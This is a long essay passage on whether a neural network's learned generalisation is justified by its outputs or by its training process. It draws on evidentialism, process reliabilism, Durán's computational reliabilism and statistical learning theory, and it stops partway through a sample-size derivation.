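# Whether learned generalisation in neural networks is justified by its outputs or by the process that forms it

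## Two standards for judging what a network has learned

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a large collection of adjustable numbers called weights. To train a network to tell healthy lungs from infected ones, developers collect examples with the desired answers attached, and a routine called an optimiser changes the weights in many small steps so that the network's outputs on those examples move towards the answers. Nobody writes out the rule for telling the lungs apart. The trained network produces an output for any input of the right format, including inputs outside the training data. The rule it applies to these new inputs is its learned generalisation.

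The usual check on that rule is a held-out test. Developers keep some examples out of training and count how many the network gets right afterwards. A good score shows that the network has not merely stored its examples. It doesn't show that the network will do well on data from elsewhere, because the held-out examples usually come from the same source as the training data. Vandenburgh (2023), in *Machine Learning and Knowledge*, describes a hospital that trains a network to detect Covid-19 in chest x-rays. The example is modelled on a case that DeGrave and colleagues published in 2021. The negative images come from one public collection and the positive images from another, and the two collections differ in how much space appears above the patient's shoulders. The network's outputs come to depend partly on that space. Its test score is excellent because the test images contain the same difference,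 but it performs worse on new images that don't. Researchers use the term "distribution shift" for such a difference between the training or test inputs and the inputs the network receives in use.

Was the hospital's network at fault because of what it output, or because of how it formed its rule? Philosophers have long asked the same question about human beliefs, and their debate has produced two standards. Both respond to a fact about examples, which a small case can illustrate.

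### Many rules fit the same examples

A lamp is wired to three switches, A, B and C. Each can be up or down, so there are eight possible settings. Someone tries five of them and writes down whether the lamp lights each time.

| A | B | C | Observed | "A is up" | "A and B are up" | "At least two are up" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| down | down | down | off | off | off | off |
| down | down | up | off | off | off | off |
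| down | up | down | off | off | off | off |
| up | up | down | on | on | on | on |
| up | up | up | on | on | on | on |
| down | up | up | not tried | off | off | on |
| up | down | down | not tried | on | off | off |
| up | down | up | not tried | on | off | on |

All three rules in the right-hand columns match every observation, but they disagree about every untried setting. A rule for this lamp is a choice of on or off for each of eight settings, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules. The five observations fix five of the choices and leave three free, so 2³ = 8 rules still fit, including these three. When many different rules fit the same finite data, this is called underdetermination.

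The data alone do not make any of the eight rules likelier than the others. Suppose a person starts with equal confidence in all 256 rules and eliminates those that the observations contradict. Eight remain, each with probability 1/8. At any untried setting, four of the eight turn the lamp on, so the probability of light there is 4 × 1/8 = 1/2, the same as before the first observation.

The same arithmetic applies to a held-out test. If the experimenter trains on four of the observed settings and saves the fifth for a test, sixteen rules fit the training data, and passing the test leaves the same eight. A test case rules out as many rules as one more training example would. It also adds a little evidence that the learning method gets things right that it was not adjusted to get right, and with a thousand test cases that evidence is strong, provided the remaining inputs resemble the tested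 ones. Real networks have far more possible inputs. A black-and-white image of 28 by 28 pixels can take about 10²³⁶ forms, and no training set covers a noticeable share of them, so something besides the data, called inductive bias, must settle which rule a network ends up with.

The philosopher Nelson Goodman gave the puzzle its best-known form with the invented colour word "grue", in a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Learning Theory* (2002) quotes. A thing is grue if someone examines it before a certain time and it is green, or if nobody does and it is blue. Every green emerald examined before that time is also grue, so the observations fit "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, though the two predict different colours for emeralds first examined later.

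### The output standard and the process standard

Under the output standard, a learned generalisation is justified if the evidence supports it or if it passes independent tests, regardless of how the network formed it. These two conditions are worth distinguishing.

The first half comes from evidentialism, which Feldman and Conee (1985) defend in *Evidentialism*. On this view, the quality of a person's evidence determines whether a belief is justified, and the justified attitude is the one that fits the evidence. "Fits" has to mean more than "does not contradict", or all eight lamp rules would pass. One way to define fit for a machine is to justify each prediction by the training examples that support it, such as its nearest neighbours, as Virani, Iyer and Yang (2019) do in *Justification-Based Reliability in Machine Learning*. A crude version can be applied to the lamp. The untried setting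 with only A down is one flip away from three observed settings, two dark and one lit, so the neighbours favour "off". Each of the other two untried settings has one dark neighbour and one lit one, so a careful system should decline to answer there. But counting flips relies on an assumption about which cases resemble each other, and if the lamp follows the "at least two" rule, the neighbours favour the wrong answer.

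The other half of the output standard requires only that someone check the generalisation against cases that played no part in forming it, with no need for a theory of support. This is closer to engineering practice, but it has the same limit as in the lamp table. Passing shows that the generalisation holds for the cases tested, and any claim about other cases has to be argued from their resemblance to those.

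The process standard holds that a learned generalisation is justified if the procedure that formed it reliably produces good generalisations. It comes from process reliabilism, an account of justified human belief that Goldman introduced in *What Is Justified Belief?* (1979). For Goldman, a process is a repeatable type of event that turns inputs into outputs, because only a type can have a success rate, such as 80 per cent. The process need not be perfect, so a justified belief can be false. Likewise, a bad rule in a network can be justified if it is a rare failure of a good procedure. Two networks can also differ in whether their generalisations are justified, even if no behavioural test could tell them apart. Suppose careful training produced one set of weights and a random number generator happened to produce an identical set. The two networks would give the same output on every input,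 but only the first could meet the process standard.

A procedure is reliable only relative to a population of cases. For the lamp, a procedure that returns the shortest rule consistent with the data would return "A is up". Given the same five observations, it would do well in a building where one switch controls each lamp and badly in one where electricians had wired each lamp to need two. Formal learning theory, a mathematical branch of epistemology, treats the emeralds similarly by comparing two methods. One predicts green until a blue emerald turns up, and the other always predicts the next grue-like change that hasn't been ruled out. If the only possibilities are that all emeralds are green or that they are grue for some date, the first method settles on the truth in every case, while the second never does if all emeralds are green. This result applies to the methods rather than to any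 single prediction, and it holds only for that list of possibilities. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the same analysis can favour grue with other lists.

The no-free-lunch theorems imply that a learning algorithm's outputs rest on an inductive bias, and *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023) raises the sceptical question of what justifies that bias. The evidence-based half of the output standard faces the same difficulty. In *The Reliabilist and the Bayesian*, Beddor (2026) points out that a person who starts from perverse assumptions can obey all the rules of probability and still grow less confident, with each green emerald, that the next will be green. Starting from perfectly even-handed assumptions doesn't help, because the person then learns nothing about the next case from the observations, as the lamp example shows. Beddor proposes that starting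 assumptions are justified insofar as they reliably track the world. If he is right, even a judgement about what the evidence supports ultimately depends on something like the process standard, applied to the assumptions rather than to the particular conclusion.

### Two things called "process"

The word "process" has two meanings in writing about machine learning, and arguments go wrong when an author switches between them. It can mean the learning procedure, which is everything that turns data into a trained network: the architecture (how the network's parts connect), the data, the training objective, the optimiser and the random seed that sets the starting weights. It can also mean the mechanism, which is the computation the trained network performs on an input. For the lamp, one network might count the raised switches and compare the count with two, while another might store eight separate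 answers. Their outputs could agree on all eight settings even though their mechanisms have little in common. The same architecture, data, objective and optimiser might produce either network, depending on the seed.

The process standard as defined above concerns the learning procedure. Goldman's original notion could also apply to how a trained network gets from an x-ray to a diagnosis, since that is also a process with inputs, outputs and a success rate. An evaluator can measure the reliability of one model by running it on many inputs. Measuring the reliability of a learning procedure means training many models with it and finding what share of them generalise well, which takes far more computation.

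*Beyond transparency* (Durán, 2025) shows how easily one discussion can combine a network's mechanism with its learning procedure. Durán distinguishes output accuracy, the correctness of the final result, from procedural accuracy, whether the steps were carried out properly. These steps may belong to the mechanism. But the signs of reliability he recommends include how people specified, coded and maintained the algorithm, which are part of the learning procedure or the work surrounding it.

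### A supported conclusion and a well-formed belief

Epistemologists draw a useful distinction between propositional and doxastic justification. According to Silva and Oliveira in *Propositional Justification and Doxastic Justification*, a person has propositional justification for a claim if she has sufficient reasons to believe it, whether or not she does. She has doxastic justification if she also believes the claim and her belief is connected in the right way to those reasons.

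Turri's *On the Relationship between Propositional and Doxastic Justification* illustrates the difference with a murder trial. The jurors have all followed the evidence, which includes a motive, an earlier threat, several eyewitnesses and fingerprints on the weapon. One juror concludes from this evidence that the defendant is guilty, while another concludes it because he looks suspicious. Both reach the same true verdict, and the evidence supports it for both, but only the first juror's belief is well formed. Turri then adds a juror who reasons from the evidence but trusts it to prove guilt because of a tea-leaf reading. Her belief rests on the right facts and is still badly formed. Turri takes this to show that a well-formed belief requires using good reasons in the right way, as well as having them.

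The hospital's network resembles the juror who goes by looks. An x-ray may contain ample evidence that the patient has Covid, but the network reaches that conclusion partly from the space above the shoulders. The tea-leaf juror is a more troubling comparison, because an inspector who asked only which facts influenced her verdict would find nothing wrong. An inspector who asked only which regions of an image influence a network's output could miss a similar fault.

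The parallel is limited because a juror forms her belief once, whereas a network's output is formed in two stages. Training produces the rule, and running the rule produces the output, so "badly formed" might refer to either stage. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) also describes the ascription of belief to artificial agents as controversial, and Herrmann and Levinstein (2025), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, observe that the study of belief in language models still lacks a unified theoretical foundation. But the comparison needs only a rule that extends beyond its data, which every trained network has, and the philosophers' phrase "inductive belief" can stand for such a rule.

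Seen this way, the two standards partly answer different questions. The evidence-based half of the output standard concerns whether a conclusion is supported. Reliabilism, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology*, is mainly a theory of whether a belief is justified, not of whether someone has grounds for forming it. Feldman and Conee accept both questions and reserve the term "well-founded" for a belief that rests on the evidence supporting it. The dispute is over the words "however it came about" in the output standard. Someone who holds that standard in full thinks the history adds nothing once the support or test results are in.

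### The network's justification and the user's

Whether a network's generalisation is justified is a different question from whether a person is justified in relying on it, and much of the literature on trust in algorithms addresses only the second. Durán explicitly defines justification for a human agent, who is justified in believing an algorithm's output if and only if a reliable algorithm produced it.

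The two answers can differ in either direction. A network may have learned the right rule before anyone has tested it, and a doctor who relied on it then would be gambling. The hospital, by contrast, has evidence from its tests, and the administrators know nothing of the shoulders, so one can argue that it is reasonable for them to trust a network with a poor rule. Vandenburgh rejects the conclusion that they should rely on it. He argues that trust requires being in a position to know that the output is correct, which takes the right answer for the right reason. High accuracy alone can be too easy to achieve. If 2 per cent of patients have a disease, a program that always answers "healthy" is right 98 per cent of the time. Defenders of reliabilism reply that a strange-looking mechanism matters only to the extent that it leads to errors in use. Neither side disputes that the relevant accuracy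 is accuracy in use, which is often lower than the score on a curated test set.

Durán's own example is a 2016 study in which Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a network on more than 1,850 identity photographs to distinguish people who had been convicted of crimes, or were wanted for them, from people without convictions. The network scored 0.954 on a standard measure of how well a classifier separates two groups. When they retrained it on randomly assigned labels, accuracy fell to 48 per cent, which suggests that the original labels matched something in the photographs, though not necessarily criminality. Durán holds that nobody is justified in believing a person to be a criminal from facial traits alone, however accurate the classifier, and that anyone who treats the high score as justification confuses a technically correct output with a reason to believe it.

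### What different kinds of evidence could settle

Philosophical cases like the jurors can show whether a standard gives acceptable verdicts when the facts are not in dispute, but not how any actual network behaves. Theorems about learning establish what a procedure achieves under stated assumptions, which may not hold in the world. For networks, the most direct test of the output standard is to train several to equal test scores and compare them on unfamiliar inputs. If they diverge, the score did not determine how they generalise. The same result could also be a problem for the process standard. Networks that differ only in their random seed share nearly all of their learning procedure, so the procedure's success rate would then be little help in deciding which of them to trust.

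Inspecting a trained network can sometimes show which mechanism it uses when tests have not, such as whether it counts switches or stores answers, but knowing the mechanism does not by itself show that it will work on new inputs. Fine-tuning experiments, in which researchers train a finished model further on a small, specific dataset, can show how far a narrow change in the data alters behaviour that the data never covered. Records of systems in use provide evidence about the inputs people actually supply, which a test set may not represent. These records rarely isolate a cause, so it may be unclear whether a failure came from the data, the rest of the learning procedure or the conditions of use.

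## Arguments from the philosophy of justification

Philosophers usually test a theory of justification on imagined cases in which all the facts are known, to see whether they can accept what it implies. Goldman arrived at process reliabilism this way. He examined several older theories, including one that counts a belief as justified if it is impossible to hold it and be wrong. Belief in any mathematical theorem meets that condition, because a theorem could not have been false. But someone who believes a difficult theorem because of badly muddled reasoning is not justified in believing it. The other theories failed on similar cases, in which a belief met the stated condition but had an absurd cause, such as a slip of a brain surgeon's hand. Goldman concluded that a correct theory must include a condition on what causes or sustains a belief.

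He then contrasted guesswork, wishful thinking and hasty generalisation, which often lead to error, with perception, memory and careful reasoning, which mostly lead to truth. The two groups differ in reliability, which comes in degrees. A person who sees a mountain goat from 30 yards away has a better justified belief than one who glimpses it at a great distance. A conclusion about a population is likewise better justified when it is drawn from a random or varied sample than from a biased one, and this applies directly to training data.

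Even perfect reasoning can lead from false premises to false conclusions, so Goldman requires only that reasoning be conditionally reliable, meaning that its conclusions are mostly true when its premises are. The premises must themselves be justified. Training a network on labelled examples resembles reasoning in this respect, with the labels as premises. Goldman admits in a note that a long chain of fairly reliable steps can be unreliable as a whole. If data go through ten independent steps of collection, labelling and processing, and each goes well 95 per cent of the time, all ten go well only about 60 per cent of the time. He replies that the everyday idea of justification does not account for this problem, and that a stricter theory, which developers would presumably need, could correct for it.

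### History and the present moment

Goldman calls his theory historical because it makes a belief's justification depend on how the belief was formed. He contrasts it with "current time-slice" theories, on which only the believer's state at the moment of belief counts. In his main example, a woman learned a fact from excellent evidence but has since forgotten the evidence. She can't defend the belief, but he holds that it is still justified. A trained network is in a similar position, since it keeps the weights that its training examples shaped but usually has no access to those examples.

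Evidentialism is a time-slice theory, because Feldman and Conee count only the evidence that a person has at the time. For example, nobody should believe that the number of ducks in the world is even, or that it is odd, because the evidence is evenly balanced. They apply the same test to a headstrong young physicist who is so pleased with his own lecture that he doesn't hear a colleague's devastating objection. The philosopher Hilary Kornblith had argued that the physicist's belief in his theory becomes unjustified, because he inquired irresponsibly. Feldman and Conee reply that if he really didn't hear the objection, his evidence is the same as before the lecture, so his belief is as justified as it was then. His conduct reflects badly on him as an inquirer, but they regard that as a separate matter.

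This result is uncomfortable when applied to machine learning, because a developer who collects data from only one convenient source may end up with a network whose rule fits all the evidence she has. Swinburne (2011) calls a belief synchronically justified if it has good grounds at the time, and diachronically justified if it also results from proper past practices, such as adequate investigation. The developer's conclusion could be synchronically but not diachronically justified.

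Evidentialism also needs an independent definition of evidence. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilism*, explaining justification by evidence is circular if "evidence" just means whatever justifies a belief, and Feldman and Conee had not shown how to define it otherwise. For networks this is a practical problem, because somebody has to decide which examples count in favour of which predictions, and much depends on that decision, as the lamp with three switches showed.

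### A reliable source that nobody has reason to trust

Laurence BonJour devised the best-known case against the idea that reliability is enough to justify a belief. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, a man named Norman is a perfectly reliable clairvoyant but has no evidence for or against his having this power. One day it causes him to believe, correctly, that the President is in New York City. BonJour holds that the belief is unjustified because it is irrational from Norman's point of view, even though a reliable process produced it.

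A reliable learning procedure could produce a network that predicts from photographs of the retina which patients will have a stroke. Its predictions could be correct 95 per cent of the time, even though nobody has tested it and no medical theory connects the photographs with strokes. The network's rule would meet the process standard, but a hospital that treated patients on the basis of its predictions would, like BonJour's clairvoyant Norman, be relying on a source it had no reason to think reliable.

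Feldman and Conee explain why Norman differs from someone who sees a book on a table. The person who sees the book has a visual experience and further evidence that such experiences usually match the facts. Some of that evidence is testimony from people she had reason to trust, who told her as a child that what she was seeing was a book. Norman has nothing comparable. On this account, a network trained on labelled photographs is less like Norman than it first appears, because each label is testimony about an image. A network whose weights came from no training at all would resemble him more closely.

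Reliabilists have mostly accepted that Norman's belief is unjustified and have tried to add a condition that excludes it. Goldman had already added one for a different case. Jones's parents, whom he has every reason to trust, tell him falsely that his memories of being seven are fabrications, but he goes on believing them. The memories are accurate and memory is reliable, but he is ignoring strong evidence. Goldman therefore requires that no other reliable process available to the believer would have led him to give up the belief. BonJour argued that a condition of this kind doesn't exclude Norman's belief, because Norman has no contrary evidence to ignore. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a later version, on which a believer must have no reason to think that the belief came from an unreliable source. This version excludes the beliefs of a man who has a device in his head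 that gives him accurate beliefs about the temperature, though he doesn't know the device is there. He has reason to distrust precise beliefs that come to him for no apparent reason.

Neither condition requires much of a developer. Goldman's examples of the extra processes include recalling evidence already acquired and working out its implications, and he doubts that a believer must always gather more. A developer would violate his condition by ignoring a failed test already on file, but not by never running the test. The obvious remedy for the retina network is to test it on patients whose outcomes are known, and that test belongs to the output standard.

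### Sound learning from false data

The demon case, by contrast, is meant to show that a belief can be justified without a reliable process. In an imagined world, people have experiences exactly like ours, but an evil demon produces those experiences, and no physical objects match what they see. Their perceptual beliefs are all false, so perception is unreliable in their world. Critics of reliabilism argue that these people are still as justified as we are, because they have the same evidence and treat it in the same way.

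A more realistic version would be a laboratory that carefully trains a network on a medical archive in which someone has secretly falsified the diagnoses. The held-out cases come from the same archive, so the network passes its test. The network's rule is well supported by the laboratory's evidence, but testing the rule on new patients with correct diagnoses would show that it is wrong.

Conditional reliability helps the process theorist here. The training may be a good way of getting from correct labels to a correct rule, and the fault may lie in the labels. Goldman uses the term "terminal-phase reliabilism" for the lesser kind of justification that a conclusion has when someone reasons soundly from unjustified premises. He considers it a real merit but not one closely tied to knowledge, which requires the whole history to be sound. His classification seems right for networks too, because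 careful training on labels that nobody had grounds to accept is careful only in its final phase.

The full demon case is harder because the unreliable process is perception, and the demon's victims have no bad premises to find. Goldman discussed the reverse case, in which a benevolent demon makes wishes come true, so that wishful thinking is reliable. His suggestions included counting a process as reliable only if it succeeds where nobody is manipulating the environment, and judging processes in every imagined world by whether they are reliable in ours. He was unsure which reply was best. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he later tried measuring reliability in "normal worlds", worlds that match our general beliefs about the actual one. John Pollock and Joseph Cruz objected in 1999 that those general beliefs might be unjustified, but Goldman had abandoned the proposal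 long before then because of his own doubts.

He also proposed splitting justification into a weak and a strong kind. A member of an ancient culture who predicts a battle by astrology, as everyone around him does, is weakly justified because nobody could fairly blame him. He isn't strongly justified, because his method doesn't work. The demon's victims are weakly justified too. This may be the most useful reply here, because it separates a judgement on the people from a judgement on what they produced. The laboratory with the falsified archive may be blameless, but its network still shouldn't be used on patients.

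### Which process produced the network?

The generality problem is the question of how broadly to describe a process before measuring its reliability. Feldman and Conee illustrate it with Jones, who looks out of his window one evening and sees a glowing disc. The disc is a luminous frisbee, and he remembers giving one to his daughter, but he likes the idea of visitors from space and manages to believe that he is seeing a flying saucer. Seeing is a generally reliable way of forming beliefs. Seeing a nearby object at night is less clearly reliable, and believing in flying saucers despite obvious evidence to the contrary is presumably unreliable. All these descriptions are true of the same event, so a reliabilist has to choose between them before judging whether Jones's belief is justified.

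The same choice arises with a network. Most optimisers use some form of gradient descent, which moves each weight in the direction that reduces the error on the examples. "Gradient descent" truly describes how the hospital's x-ray network was trained, but it also covers the training of many other networks, good and bad. "Gradient descent on this architecture and this data" is narrower. If 90 of 100 such runs, each with a different random seed, produce a network that works well on the wards, the procedure is 90 per cent reliable under that description. "This run with this seed" describes a single event, so its success rate is 100 per cent if the network is good and zero if it isn't.

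When the process is described as narrowly as possible, as a single training run, the process standard is no longer independent of the output standard, because calling the run reliable only means that the network turned out well. Goldman saw this danger in the human case. He replied that people ordinarily describe processes broadly, and he tentatively suggested that a relevant process should accept inputs with any content. This would exclude the process of believing whatever the Pope asserts, which would be perfectly reliable if the Pope were infallible. Taken strictly, it would also exclude "gradient descent on this data", but developers need that description because the same code can produce a good network from one dataset and a bad one from another.

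Other philosophers have looked to psychology for natural kinds of process. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Conee and Feldman returned to the problem in 1998 and set three conditions for a solution: it must not choose the description of the process case by case, it must give defensible verdicts, and it must not be evidentialism under another name. They looked for a solution in common sense, science and context, and found the prospects bleak.

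Networks are in one respect an easier case than people. The training code is already a function from data and a seed to a set of weights, and anyone can run it again, whereas nobody can rerun Jones's evening at the window. It is still an open question which inputs to vary, and the answer arguably depends on the decision at hand. A company that plans to retrain a model every month should vary the seed and the data, because it will depend on future runs. A hospital that has bought one finished model should vary the patients. This appeal to context wouldn't satisfy Conee and Feldman as a theory of justification, but it gives a usable number as long as people state what they varied.

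The same difficulty applies to the output standard. Vandenburgh imagines a Covid detector that mistakes SARS for Covid. It is accurate in a hospital that sees almost no SARS and inaccurate where SARS is common. Reporting its accuracy therefore requires choosing a population of patients, just as reporting a training procedure's reliability requires choosing a population of runs.

### Two networks with identical weights

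Suppose that the lamp with three switches lights only when A and B are both up. An engineer trains a small network on the five recorded settings, using a procedure that finds the correct rule for 95 per cent of the lamps in her building, including this one. A separate program assigns random weights to a network of the same architecture, and by coincidence they all match the trained network's weights. Assume for simplicity that the program is equally likely to produce any of the 256 possible rules. It then produces the correct one about 0.4 per cent of the time.

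The two networks give the same answer at all eight settings, so under the testing half of the output standard, either both are justified or neither is.

The evidence-based half depends on who has the evidence. If the engineer has it, her five observations bear on the rule "A and B are up" in the same way whichever network computes it. If the network itself must have it, the evidence must be in the weights, and any evidence in one set of weights is also in the other. Feldman and Conee assess an attitude by the evidence a person has, however she came to have it, so on their view the random weights don't lack evidence merely because no observation shaped them. Feldman and Conee could still distinguish the two rules with their notion of a well-founded belief. Both rules would be equally justified, but only the trained network's would be well-founded, since only that network has its rule because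 of the five observations.

Under the process standard, the trained network's rule is justified and the random network's is not, because training succeeds 95 per cent of the time and the random procedure almost never does. The random network resembles the brain surgeon's patient because it acquired its correct rule by accident. This verdict assumes that "process" means the learning procedure. Once their weights are set, both networks turn switch settings into answers by the same mechanism, which is right in all eight cases, so someone who applied reliabilism to that mechanism would treat them alike.

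Linda Zagzebski, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, argues that a good cup of espresso is no better for having come from a reliable machine. Similarly, a network's history seems not to matter to a user who already knows that both networks are right at every setting. Most users know much less. If the engineer knew only how each network came about, she should be 95 per cent confident in the trained one and have almost no confidence in the random one. If she then found that the two files matched, she should be equally confident in both, because the trained network's history is evidence about the rule they share. An evidentialist can accept all of this. A reliabilist can reply that without the trained twin, the engineer would have had no reason to trust the random network before testing it.

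The case changes if the engineer tests random networks and keeps only those that pass, as researchers have done with real networks. Eight of the 256 rules match the five observations, so on average one draw in 32 passes. Only one of those eight rules is correct, so seven out of eight networks she could keep would be wrong about the lamp despite passing every test. If she also tested the three remaining settings, only the correct rule would pass, and drawing at random would be part of a perfectly reliable procedure.

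Goldman's theory allows for this, because he counts the processes that sustain a belief as well as those that produce it. If the engineer keeps a network because it passed a test, the test is part of that network's history. Developers routinely choose between candidate models by their scores on held-out data, so most networks in use have output checks in their history. The number of candidates also matters, because a pass from the only network tried is better evidence than a pass with the same score from the best of thousands.

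### Durán's indicators of reliability

Durán develops computational reliabilism as an alternative to what he calls transparency. On the transparency view, a person is justified in believing an algorithm's output if someone has shown which steps inside the algorithm led to it and she has reasons to believe that these are the real steps. LIME, one tool for showing this, fits a simple model to a classifier's behaviour around a single case. If a classifier predicts flu, LIME might show that sneezing and headache counted towards the prediction and that the absence of fatigue counted against it.

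Durán objects that this is circular, because it defends an output by pointing to the same functions that produced it. The objection has some force when the inner workings are the only support offered. It is less convincing against transparency in general, since a report on those workings can also give a reason to reject an output. Durán concedes in a footnote that a defender of explanation tools could use them to argue that the classifier of criminal faces ignored everything scientifically relevant.

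In computational reliabilism, support for an algorithm's outputs comes from outside the algorithm. Durán calls the sources of this support "reliability indicators" and sorts them into three groups: technical performance, scientific practice and the judgement of wider communities. Some of his examples fall into different groups when sorted by what a person would examine.

| Indicator | Durán's group | What a person examines |
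|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, error rates and benchmark scores | Technical performance | Outputs |
| Comparison of predictions with records of earlier patients | Technical performance | Outputs |
| Rules for collecting and curating data | Technical performance | How people built the system |
| Choice of architecture | Technical performance | How people built the system |
| Expert judgement in setting parameters | Scientific practice | How people built the system |
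| Use of accepted theories and models | Scientific practice | How people built the system |
| Replication of results | Wider communities | Outputs |
| Scientific debate about a result | Wider communities | Both |

Several of the indicators are therefore output checks, which a supporter of the output standard would also want. This overlap is expected, because Durán defines a reliable algorithm as one that produces true outputs most of the time. He adds that reliability is about what the algorithm tends to do, not just its record so far, so he also wants to know how people built it.

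Durán's main example is BenevolentAI, a system that searches biomedical data for new uses of existing drugs. Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, researchers used it to identify baricitinib, an arthritis drug, as a possible treatment. He compares it with an imaginary system that suggests the same drug from data analysis alone, without any built-in knowledge of diseases, genes or drug mechanisms. He thinks researchers would be better justified in believing the real system. They could become justified in believing the imaginary one too, but only after fitting its suggestion into what else they knew about the disease and running clinical trials. Evidence about outputs can therefore make up for a poor pedigree, though in medicine it is slow and expensive to get. The real system's good pedigree didn't remove the need for such evidence. Other scientists soon warned that baricitinib might weaken patients'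 defences against other viruses, and the researchers who had proposed the drug accepted limits on its use.

Durán acknowledges that he has no general method for weighing the indicators or resolving conflicts between them. This is a serious gap, because the hard cases are those where they conflict. He says that good technical performance is necessary but not sufficient, which settles the case of the face classifier, since it did well on accuracy but badly on its connection with established knowledge about crime. But this principle doesn't help a hospital choose between a model with better test results and one with better documentation.

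A check also has to be independent of the thing it checks. In a case by Jonathan Vogel, discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a driver named Roxanne trusts her fuel gauge without any reason to think it works. Each time she looks at it, she notes that the gauge reads "full" and that the tank is full, although the gauge is her only source for both. After many readings, she concludes that the gauge is accurate. The gauge happens to work, so every step she takes is reliable, and simple reliabilism implies that her conclusion is justified. But a broken gauge would have passed the same test. A developer who graded a network against labels the network had produced would make the same mistake.

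### Reliable for the wrong reason

Vandenburgh accepts that a reliable network can give its users justified beliefs, but denies that this is enough for trust, because a justified belief can be true by luck. Someone who reads 8:14 from a stopped clock at 8:14 has a true belief and a decent reason for it, but doesn't know the time. Vandenburgh thinks machine learning is closer to a court case that philosophers often discuss. A bus has caused a crash, and the only evidence against the Blue Bus company is that it runs 80 per cent of the buses in the city. A court that blamed the company for every such crash would usually be right, but most people still think a court shouldn't stop investigating, or impose a punishment, on that evidence alone.

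On his account, the missing condition is safety, in a technical sense. A belief is safe if it could not easily have been false, meaning that it is also true in similar situations where the person would still hold it. He applies this to a network that distinguishes gulls from warblers partly by whether there is water in the background. The network may be very accurate, because gulls are usually near water. But if it would also call a warbler in front of the same water a gull, then even its correct answers about gulls are unsafe. He argues that reliability alone cannot reveal this, because the images that would expose the problem may never occur in practice.

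A reliabilist can fairly reply that the test population should be wider. If warblers near water matter, evaluators can include them in the test, and the accuracy will fall. The disagreement is then about which cases the test should include, and inspecting a network's mechanism is one way to find candidates. Vandenburgh himself describes tests on constructed images that pair healthy lungs with backgrounds taken from Covid patients.

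He also warns against treating every odd feature as a fault. For example, a program might receive two numbers, *x* and *y*, each either 0 or 1, and have to report the value of *x*. It calculates *z* = *x* + 0.3*xy* and outputs 1 if *z* is more than 0.5, and 0 otherwise. When *x* is 0, *z* is 0. When *x* is 1, *z* is 1 or 1.3, depending on *y*. An inspector would correctly report that the irrelevant number *y* affects the calculation, but the program's output is right in all four possible cases. Reliance on an irrelevant feature is therefore a reason to look for errors, but it does not prove that there are any.

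### Moral justification and the limits of accuracy

Smart, James and colleagues (2020), in *Why Reliabilism Is Not Enough*, defend reliabilism as an account of why people may believe opaque models. They compare a trained network with an expert birdwatcher who correctly identifies a rare flycatcher without being able to explain every step. They also claim that anyone who relies on an opaque model's output is implicitly a reliabilist. This seems too strong because, as Vandenburgh points out, an evidentialist can say that an accurate model's output is itself good evidence, so believing it fits what the user knows.

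They also warn that a process is reliable only within limits. Dragonflies find water by the polarised light it reflects, but oil polarises light even more strongly, so the same process often leads them to land in pools of oil, where they become stuck. Smart and colleagues conclude that anyone who relies on a model should keep checking whether it still suits the population it serves.

Smart and colleagues' main objection concerns decisions about people. COMPAS is a program that estimates how likely a prisoner is to be arrested again, and courts have used its scores in deciding whether to release someone. Smart and colleagues argue that even if the scores were reliable, that alone would not morally justify using them, because the person affected must be able to contest the decision and somebody must be answerable for it. The model can't take some changes in a prisoner's circumstances into account,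 even if he reports them, and a statistical pattern among 10,000 prisoners doesn't explain why he in particular would offend again.

This objection to relying on reliability alone applies equally to the output standard. A prisoner who learned that the model had passed every independent test would still have no way to challenge his own score. Smart and colleagues recommend surrounding such models with procedures, designed and tested for the purpose, in which a person can hear an objection and take responsibility for the result.

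## What theorems about learning guarantee

The lamp example assumes that the engineer's procedure finds the correct rule for 95 per cent of lamps. Statistical learning theory, a branch of mathematics, can sometimes derive such a figure from the number of training examples and the range of rules the procedure chooses from. The theory is harder to apply to large neural networks, but simple cases show what kind of claim a learning guarantee is.

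### Training error and true error

Suppose a procedure receives *m* examples, each consisting of an input *x* and its correct label *y*. The theory assumes that these examples, and all the cases the rule meets later, are independent draws from one unknown probability distribution. The true error of a rule *h* is the chance that it gets the next draw wrong:

L(*h*) = Pr[*h*(*x*) ≠ *y*]

Nobody can calculate this without knowing the distribution, but a developer can calculate the training error, L̂(*h*), the share of the *m* examples that *h* gets wrong.

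Empirical risk minimisation means choosing a rule with the lowest training error from a fixed set of candidate rules, called a hypothesis class and written H. Network training only approximates this. Sterkenburg, in *Values in Machine Learning*, gives the example of a 1989 network for reading handwritten digits. Gradient descent needs a measure that changes smoothly with the weights, and the number of mistakes doesn't, so the developers instead minimised the average squared difference between the network's outputs and the desired ones.

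For a single rule fixed in advance, the training error approaches the true error as examples accumulate. But empirical risk minimisation picks a rule because it did well on the examples, and with enough candidates some will do well by luck. If 2²⁰ rules (about a million) each guess at random on 20 yes-or-no examples, on average one gets all 20 right.

A "probably approximately correct" guarantee limits how much harm such luck can do. Let *ĥ* be the rule that the procedure selects. The class is learnable if, for any margin ε and any failure probability δ, there is a sample size beyond which

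Pr[L(*ĥ*) ≤ min L(*h*) + ε] ≥ 1 − δ

regardless of the distribution. Here min L(*h*) is the true error of the best rule in the class. "Approximately correct" refers to ε, the amount by which the selected rule may be worse than the best one available. "Probably" refers to δ, the chance of drawing an unrepresentative sample on which the procedure fails.

### 370 training examples or 93 tests

The sample size is easy to derive when the class is finite and contains a perfectly correct rule. Call a rule bad if its true error is greater than ε. A bad rule gets one random example right with probability less than 1 − ε, so it gets *m* of them right with probability less than (1 − ε)ᵐ, which is at most e^(−εm). There are at most |H| bad rules, where |H| is the size of the class, so the chance that any of them fits all the examples is at most |H| × e^(−εm). Making this no greater than δ requires

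*m* ≥ (ln |H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε

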